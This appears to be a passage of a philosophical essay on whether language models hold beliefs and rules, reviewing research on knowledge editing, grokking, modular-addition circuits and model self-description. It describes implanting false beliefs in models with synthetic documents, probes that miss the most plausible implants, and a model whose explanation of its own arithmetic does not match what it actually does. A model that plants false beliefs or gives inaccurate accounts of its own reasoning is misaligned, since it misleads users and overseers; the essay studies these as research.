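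Models did worse on reversed questions, except when they could choose the answer from a list. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the fact but had trouble recalling it. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that a model could have used the fact unprompted. Suppose a model learned that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. When asked which band played its first gig there, it may fail to recall the name. If a list of options includes "Oasis", the list supplies that name, and the model can go from the band to the club, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning in writing might help similarly, by letting the model name some bands and check each one.

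Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, where more effort can bring back something one already knows. Failures to combine facts are more like Lewis's failure to connect Nassau Street with the railway. The experiments on language models test each premise separately and then put both in the prompt, where the models usually draw the simplest conclusions. So the models have the premises and can make the inference, but not from memory in one pass.

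This doesn't mean they believed the conclusion all along. If a model can't get from Russ to Showing in one pass, then for tasks that allow only one pass, it doesn't believe that Russ's spouse was born there. In the Boardwalk club case, the model has stored the proposition itself but fails to access this explicit belief.

### Changing a fact to see what else changes

Changing a premise can show whether a belief is derived, as in the case of Cynthia's beer. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) ran this test by editing facts stored in models. For instance, if an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should now treat Jack as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. They prepared 4,000 edits, but counted only the edits that had worked and the questions whose background facts the model had already learned.

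On average, the edited models answered between 38% and 66% of the questions correctly. They nearly always applied the change when a question used another name for the same person, but were much less reliable about what followed logically. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, by 29 percentage points for one model. These were small, early models, but *ChainEdit* (2025) still calls logical consequences the most challenging kind of change to produce.

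If an edited model had stored the old consequence separately, it should go on giving the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined samples of failures and found that the models gave the old answer in only 10% to 32% of them. In the rest, the models declined to answer or gave an answer that was wrong both before and after the edit. So in most failures the model had not kept an old belief, and some failures may show only that the editing method damaged the model.

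### Conclusions that training draws

Training can also produce a belief that no document states. For example, documents might each give the distance between a known city and a place called City X, without saying what City X is. A reader with a map could work out that it is Paris. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models can infer hidden facts from scattered training data and put them into words.

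Training may explain why a model could do this and yet fail to connect Russ with Showing. Taking City X to be Paris would help the model predict every document, so training favours it. Knowing where Russ's spouse was born doesn't help with any document that mentions only the marriage or only the birthplace. If this is right, the inference happens during training, and the model may finish with an explicit belief that City X is Paris. To call the belief derived, we would need evidence that the model works it out from the distances each time someone asks.

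### Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how fully a model takes on a false claim. They tested 24 such claims, from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. To teach a claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true. A language model wrote these documents, which were mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with editing the model directly and with putting a persuasive text in the prompt.

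They first tested whether the model used the claim without being asked about it. They had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the model trained on documents and the one given the persuasive prompt usually reasoned from the false claim, while the directly edited model did so less often. The false law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

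This looks like good evidence of derived belief, but the model may have read some of the consequences instead of deriving them. The researchers based the documents on a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and that description included some of the claim's implications. The documents are less likely to have covered more remote consequences, so the estimates about planets are better evidence than the safety rules.

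Drawing consequences from a claim is also not enough for believing it, since people do this with claims they merely suppose. To distinguish belief from supposition, the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The model with the persuasive prompt often gave up the claim, while the one trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the model arguing against it. In a separate test on Qwen 3 32B, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens made little difference to the implanted beliefs.

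*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get a similar effect without training a new model for each claim. The researchers trained a model on documents written as if the facts in a marked part of the prompt were true. The trained model held such facts more firmly than an ordinary model would, but gave them up under repeated challenge more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

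Even the document method had trouble with absurd claims. A model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. We therefore can't simply say that it believed the law or that it didn't. It has one belief for solving problems and another for criticising texts, much as Egan thought that different beliefs guide a person in different contexts.

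Slocum and colleagues also used probes to compare implanted claims with ordinary knowledge. Standard truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. They did so even for claims implanted by the persuasive prompt, which the model abandoned under pressure, so this result doesn't establish that a model firmly believes a claim. The researchers then trained stricter probes to pick out implanted falsehoods in a smaller model. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted with documents. The researchers warn that a model may still believe a claim that a probe detects as implanted. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe might respond to traces of that.

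### Whether models ought to be coherent

A person who uses a law in one answer and rejects it in the next is being irrational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether we can criticise a language model in the same way. They distinguish an irrational system, which breaks norms that apply to it, from an arational one, such as a toaster, to which the norms don't apply.

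Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs aim at truth. It is a mistake to believe that one is the head chef of a French restaurant when one isn't, but not to imagine it. In a model trained only to predict text, the internal states aim at predicting the next token, and they can succeed even if they represent the world falsely. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs, and that it needn't be coherent, since the text it has to predict is full of contradictions. Fine-tuning that rewards true answers can make the same states aim at truth. They can then be beliefs, and they ought to be consistent because the truth is consistent.

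On this view, GPT-3's reversal failures were not irrational, because Berglund and colleagues used versions without such fine-tuning. Most chatbots have had it. Hofweber and colleagues mention the worry that human raters can reward only what they themselves believe to be true. A dispositionalist would also question the view's starting point, since on a dispositionalist account a model with the right pattern of behaviour has beliefs whatever its training aimed at. Hofweber and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that models represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that there is strong evidence that models do, but leave open whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires.

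Coherence also applies to degrees of belief, or credences. Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure a model's credence in p by asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probability that it assents, as(p), with the probability that it dissents, ds(p):

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.6, says no with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question. Its credence in p is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If it is equally likely to say yes and no when asked about not-p, its credence in not-p is 0.5. The two add up to 1.25, when they should add up to 1. (The measure assumes that the model isn't lying.)

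The philosopher James Joyce showed in 1998 why credences in a proposition and its negation that don't add up to 1 are a fault in anyone who aims at the truth. Credences can be scored by adding up the squares of their distances from the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1, a false one counts as 0, and a lower score is better. The model's credences of 0.75 in p and 0.5 in not-p score 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 if p is true and 0.75² + 0.5² = 0.8125 if it is false. Credences of 0.625 and 0.375, which do add up to 1, are closer to the truth either way, scoring about 0.281 if p is true and 0.781 if it is false.

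These norms require a model's beliefs to be coherent, but they don't require it to believe everything that follows from what it has learned. A model that can't answer where Russ's spouse was born hasn't contradicted itself. But if an edited model answers that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son and also that he isn't related to Johnny Depp's daughter, the norms require it to resolve the conflict. Hofweber and colleagues hold that the norms apply even though the model didn't choose the edit, because they concern the beliefs it has now, not how it acquired them.

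Such a conflict doesn't prove that the model is irrational. A fine-tuned model has learned both to tell the truth and to predict inconsistent text, so a contradiction might mean that it is failing at the first task or succeeding at the second. To tell which, researchers need to know how inconsistent the training text was, and nobody knows this for today's large models. Hofweber and colleagues therefore trained a new model on partly artificial text whose inconsistency they could control. Its probabilities followed how inconsistent the text was, which they take as a sign that the norms have some effect. When they edited its beliefs, however, the changes to its other probabilities fell far short of those an ideally rational believer would make.

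## Whether the rules learned by trained networks are beliefs

Nobody writes rules into a trained network, so a researcher has to find out whether the network has a governing rule before asking whether that rule is a belief.

### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 Davies set out three conditions for saying that a network has tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

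We can describe a network semantically only if its inputs and outputs stand for something. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" clearly do, and describing them by what they stand for reveals that all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower's location lead to the same city.

A pattern in a network's outputs is causally systematic if it passes the common-causal-factor test, which requires the same causal factor to help produce every instance of the pattern. A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail this test.

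Syntactic structure (not in the grammatical sense) requires the inputs in a pattern to share a physical property that makes the network treat them alike. In Syst, the system that reads strings aloud by letter-sound rules, all strings that begin with b share that first letter, which triggers the rule for b.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail this last condition. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with context. "Coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the sentences about coffee share no pattern, nothing ensures that they engage the same component, so the network isn't causally systematic either.

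Budding replies that the inputs needn't share an identical property. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to guide related inputs towards the same processing.

Closeness makes a shared component more likely but doesn't guarantee one. "Eiffel Tower" and "Brandenburg Gate" are probably close together too, since people write similar sentences about them, yet the network has to link one to Paris and the other to Berlin. Budding therefore also relies on experiments that changed what happens inside a model.

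### Locating and editing a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing. They ran a language model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored the original activations at one place in the network. If "Seattle" became likely again, those activations must have carried information that the model uses to answer.

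Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's internal state only in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a part called an MLP, which processes each position separately. At the end of the name, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers work like a look-up table that takes in a subject's name and returns facts about that subject.

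They then changed the weights of one MLP so that a name would lead to a different fact, using a method they called ROME. They tested it on 7,500 false claims, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model always favoured the new answer over the old one when the prompt used the original wording, and did so 96.4% of the time when the prompt was paraphrased. The edit also had to leave similar subjects unchanged. For other subjects that shared the old answer, the edited model favoured the truth 75.4% of the time, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the new claims just as reliably, but the model then favoured the truth about those other subjects only 40.4% of the time.

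Budding treats these results as preliminary evidence of a common causal factor, because one change altered the answers to many wordings of a question but few other answers. She also mentions a reason for caution. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in the model GPT-J and found many of them outside the layers that researchers usually edit. They also measured the correlation between how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit worked there. It was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

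Hase and colleagues successfully edited facts at nearly every layer they tried, whether or not the fact seemed to be stored there. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in others.

If so, a successful edit might add a common causal factor rather than change an existing one. List stores the sound of each string separately. Suppose an engineer adds a device to it that replaces the opening sound with "p" whenever a string begins with b. All 25 readings would change together, although List never had a rule for b.

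The edits are better evidence for Budding's weakened condition on inputs. The engineer's device could work only because the 25 strings share a letter. ROME likewise needs a way to recognise the subject, so it averages the model's internal state for the name over 50 short random openings. The edit then works in sentences with other openings, so the states for a name must be similar enough across contexts for one component to pick them out. To show that the original answers also had a common cause, researchers would need to disable a component in an unedited model and check whether the model failed on every wording of the question but still answered other questions.

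It is also unclear whether such a component would contain a stored fact or a rule. According to Meng and colleagues, a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The component therefore resembles a rule for getting from "Space Needle" to "Seattle", like the whale rule, which also worked in only one direction. But it concerns a single landmark, and we would expect an explicit belief to be a distinct structure that carries a particular fact. A network that has learned something more general is a better test.

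### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues described how a small network adds numbers modulo 113. The total starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network that language models use.

With 113 numbers, there are 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, or about 3,800. It soon answered those correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. A list of 3,800 answers couldn't have produced the other 8,900 or so, so the network must have learned something more general.

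By examining the weights, the researchers found that the network places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. Going 100 places round a circle of 113, and then another 50, ends at 37. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

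It then gives every possible answer c a score, which depends on how far c is from the right answer on the circle. One circle would not separate the answers very clearly, because places next to the right answer would score almost as well. The network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If all five counted equally, the score for c as the answer to a + b would be

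score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The right answer gets 1 from each circle, for a total of 5. An answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998 from the circle with steps of 14, because eight steps cover 112 places, almost exactly one full turn. On the circle with steps of 35, it lands almost opposite the right answer and gets −0.990. Its total over the five circles is about 1.4. The network gives the circles somewhat different weights, but a wrong answer's scores from different circles cancel out in the same way.

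Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted version of the formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. They also checked this account by intervening on the network. When they replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 MLP neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, its accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them.

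This is much stronger evidence of a governing rule than the edits to facts. Each circle contributes to all 12,769 sums, and its contribution explains why the answers are totals. A shared power supply would also contribute to every sum, but it wouldn't explain that. The network also meets Davies's original condition on syntactic structure, so Budding's weaker condition isn't needed here. The number 50, for example, always enters the network as the same embedding, apart from a marker of its place in the sum.

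For roughly the first 1,400 rounds of training, the network memorised its examples. Between then and round 9,400, the circles formed, but the network's accuracy on new sums stayed low. It then lost most of what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new sums jumped. Throughout the last two stages it answered the training sums correctly, at first mainly from memory and later by the general method, so testing it only on those sums would not have revealed the change.

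### Different procedures for the same sums

Quine asked how we could tell which of two rules guides a speaker if both fit everything the speaker says. Researchers can answer this question for some small networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59. They found that some networks used the method just described, which they called the Clock, and others used a different method, the Pizza, though both kinds got every sum right.

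The Pizza method also places numbers on a circle, but takes the point midway between them instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 through the centre to 8. The network can therefore find the total by working out which line the midpoint is on, which is like finding the right slice of a pizza.

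The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a total of 8 from a total of 10. With 59 places, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close enough to cause mistakes. Extra circles help because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. When the researchers limited a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got them all right.

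An intact Pizza network makes no mistakes, but it still gives the right answer a lower score when the numbers are nearly opposite. The Clock's score doesn't depend on the distance between the numbers in this way. For the network that Zhong and colleagues identified as using the Pizza method, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Quine wanted this sort of evidence because it goes beyond the answers the network gives.

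The method a network learned depended on its design. Networks in which attention played a large part tended to learn the Clock, and the others tended to learn the Pizza. Some networks may combine the two, and many learned other methods that don't use circles.

Whether the two methods count as different rules depends on how much detail we include in describing them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers, and the right answer is the one that best fits all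 the groups. The groups have fuzzy edges, so McCracken and colleagues call the procedure an approximate version of the theorem. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also closely links the methods, since the flat discs of the Pizza are a projection of a doughnut-shaped arrangement found in other networks.

These researchers can agree about what each network does and disagree only about which of its features matter. Zhong and colleagues' description is more useful for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, while McCracken and colleagues' explains why networks with different designs need similar numbers of circles. We therefore have to say which rule we mean before asking whether a network believes it. "The total starts again at 0 after 112" is at least something a person could believe about addition, but the details of the sines and cosines are much harder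 to see as the content of a belief.

A network can also follow a simple rule that researchers fail to recognise. Earlier studies of networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number found what looked like a messy mixture of all possible frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture appeared because those studies used mathematical tools suited to addition. Analysis with a suitable tool showed that the network converts multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms.

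Working modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. So when researchers find no rule in a network, they may have looked for it in the wrong terms.

### How a language model adds, and how it says it adds

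Unlike the networks above, a language model can describe its rules, but its description may be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out 36 + 59. They found that it used two routes in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

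When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. It had probably learned this explanation from text written by people, whereas training had shaped its own way of adding without requiring the model to describe it.

Two rules are involved here. The parallel method governed the answer, but the model gave no sign of being able to state it. The carrying method is something the model represents and can explain, so it may well have an explicit belief about how to add. If it also believed that it had carried the 1 on this occasion, that belief was false. Asking a system which rule it follows can therefore bring out a belief about a different rule. (If the model wrote out the carrying step by step before answering, the school method could guide it after all.)

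The routes are less isolated than the rules of grammar in Stich's example. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also used its component for adding a 6 and a 9 in other contexts, such as working out the year in a citation from the journal's volume number. But a calculator can help with both sums and dates, so this reuse falls well short of showing that the model can reason about the rule.

### Looking ahead in chess

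In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues found that a chess network represents some of the moves it is about to make. The program Leela Chess Zero normally combines this network with a search through possible lines of play. The researchers switched off the search, so the network had to choose a move in one pass.

They chose difficult positions in which the best move works only because of a particular follow-up. For instance, a player might sacrifice a knight because this allows a checkmate with the rook on the next turn. If the network takes the follow-up into account, the square where the rook will land should affect its choice. Replacing the activations for that square with activations from a slightly altered position harmed the network's choice far more than doing the same to most other squares. The researchers also trained a probe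 that predicted the network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single clear line of play.

The future move is an active representation, and the intervention suggests that the network uses it. To get from the future move to the present one, the network seems to follow something more like a rule, roughly "prefer a move that prepares a strong follow-up". The network doesn't seem to store this rule as a sentence, and the experiments don't show that it uses the same rule in every position. Networks can combine a general method with many narrower rules. For example, Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that the Othello network relies partly on its representation of the board and partly on a collection of rules of thumb.

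Goldstein and Levinstein also describe the finding that a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, looks ahead when writing poetry, activating possible rhyming words before it writes the line that leads to them. We can explain such output by saying that the system represents a particular outcome, whether or not it believes a rule about planning.

### Models that describe their own habits

The best candidates for governing beliefs in trained networks come from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money, in which the correct answer was always the riskier option. A typical question might offer a certain $50 or a small chance of winning much more. The training examples never described this as taking risks. When later asked to describe its attitude to risk, the model used words such as "bold". A model trained to choose the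 safer options described itself as cautious. In another experiment, they trained models to write code with security flaws, and these models reported that their code was insecure.

No training example contained the answers to these questions, so the models weren't repeating a description from training. Their descriptions were broadly right, unlike Claude's account of how it adds.

The description "I take risks" differs in content from the rule, so it doesn't show that the rule has become available as a premise. Someone who follows the rule treats the riskier option as the one to choose, and the corresponding belief would be something like "the riskier option is better". "I take risks" is a claim about oneself, and a person can believe it while thinking that taking risks is foolish, as a gambler does when he knows that he gambles too much.

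So the experiment is good evidence that the models acquired a belief about their rule, at least on views that allow language models to have beliefs. It is less clear whether they had this belief before anyone asked. A model might form it only when asked, by imagining a choice and noticing which option it favours, like Ruth with her confident speakers. But a model that has to answer in one word has little room to do this in writing.

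The model's choices and its descriptions of itself could also have a common cause. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning*, examined several results of this kind and found that fine-tuning largely amounted to adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, which pushed it towards a general concept such as risk. The same push could make the model choose gambles and call itself bold. In that case, the model wouldn't have learned a rule about choices and then formed a separate belief by observing that rule.

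A common cause of the model's choices and self-descriptions still doesn't make the rule a premise in the model's reasoning. Anxiety may make a person both avoid flying and call themselves nervous, without the person inferring either from the other. But the common cause does make the rule less isolated than Stich's grammatical states, because whatever drives the choices also affects what the model says about itself.

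### The checklist for trained networks

The table applies the earlier questions to four of these cases. "Retraining" means changing the network's weights, which is different from the network evaluating the evidence for itself.

| Question | Addition network | Claude's addition | Chess network | Risk-taking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule connect representations? | Yes, two numbers with a total | Yes, two numbers with a total | Yes, a later move with the next one | Yes, a set of options with a choice |
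| Can the system reason from what the rule says? | No | No sign of it | No sign of it | It can describe the habit, but may not reason from it |
| Does contrary evidence weaken the rule? | Only through retraining | Only through retraining, as far as we know | Only through retraining | Unknown without retraining |
| Does it serve different goals? | No | It helps with sums and dates | No, only with playing well | Unknown |
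| Does the system have the concepts? | Doubtful | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
| Can it become aware of the rule? | No | It describes a different rule | No | It describes the habit correctly |
| Does the rest of its behaviour fit? | It has no other behaviour | Its explanation doesn't fit | Only its moves | Its self-description fits |

On Fodor's view, none of these rules is a belief, because a system can follow a rule without representing it. Fodor could still accept that the networks represent numbers and chess moves, and that the risk-taking model stores the claim that it takes risks. Cummins would agree that the rules aren't beliefs, since the networks carry them out but can't use them as premises.

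Stich and Evans would judge each rule by how many different purposes the system can use it for. The addition network's rule does very badly by this standard because it has only one use. Claude's method of adding does a little better. The risk-taking model's rule comes closest to meeting the standard, but describing the habit is only one further use, and the experiments leave open whether the model can use the rule for many others.

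Dennett would ask whether describing a network as a believer helps us predict what it does. Calling the addition network a believer adds almost nothing to saying that it computes sums modulo 113. Saying that the chess network expects to deliver checkmate with its rook is useful, because it explains why the network gives up a knight. But that is a belief about a particular game, not about the rule the network uses to plan.

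Schwitzgebel's account gives the risk-taking model the strongest claim to a belief. Its choices and its descriptions of itself fit the pattern we expect of someone who thinks risks are worth taking. But we don't know whether it would defend risky choices in an argument, and it may have no feelings, such as disappointment when a gamble fails, so it might be a borderline case. The addition network has too little of the pattern to be even a borderline case.

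Chalmers suggests describing such systems in terms of generalised propositional attitudes, which include states that aren't beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. This lets us describe them without first settling whether they have minds. A thermostat may have one such attitude when it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees, and another when it aims at 70. Similarly, we could say that the addition network represents 37 as the total of 100 and 50. This describes its individual answers, but doesn't tell us whether it also has an attitude to the general rule that produces them.

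Further experiments on the risk-taking model could help. Researchers could tell it that it will work with a partner and that the pair should take moderate risks overall, then ask it to choose between a bold partner and a cautious one. If it chose the cautious partner because of its own boldness, it would be using "I take risks" as a premise. To test the rule itself, they could change the model's goal, as with the chess program that is trying to lose. For example, they could ask it to choose between a certain $50 and a one-in-ten chance of $200 for a client who must have $50 today. If the model still picked the gamble, even though it could explain why the client needed the certain payment, it would be following a habit that its other beliefs couldn't correct.
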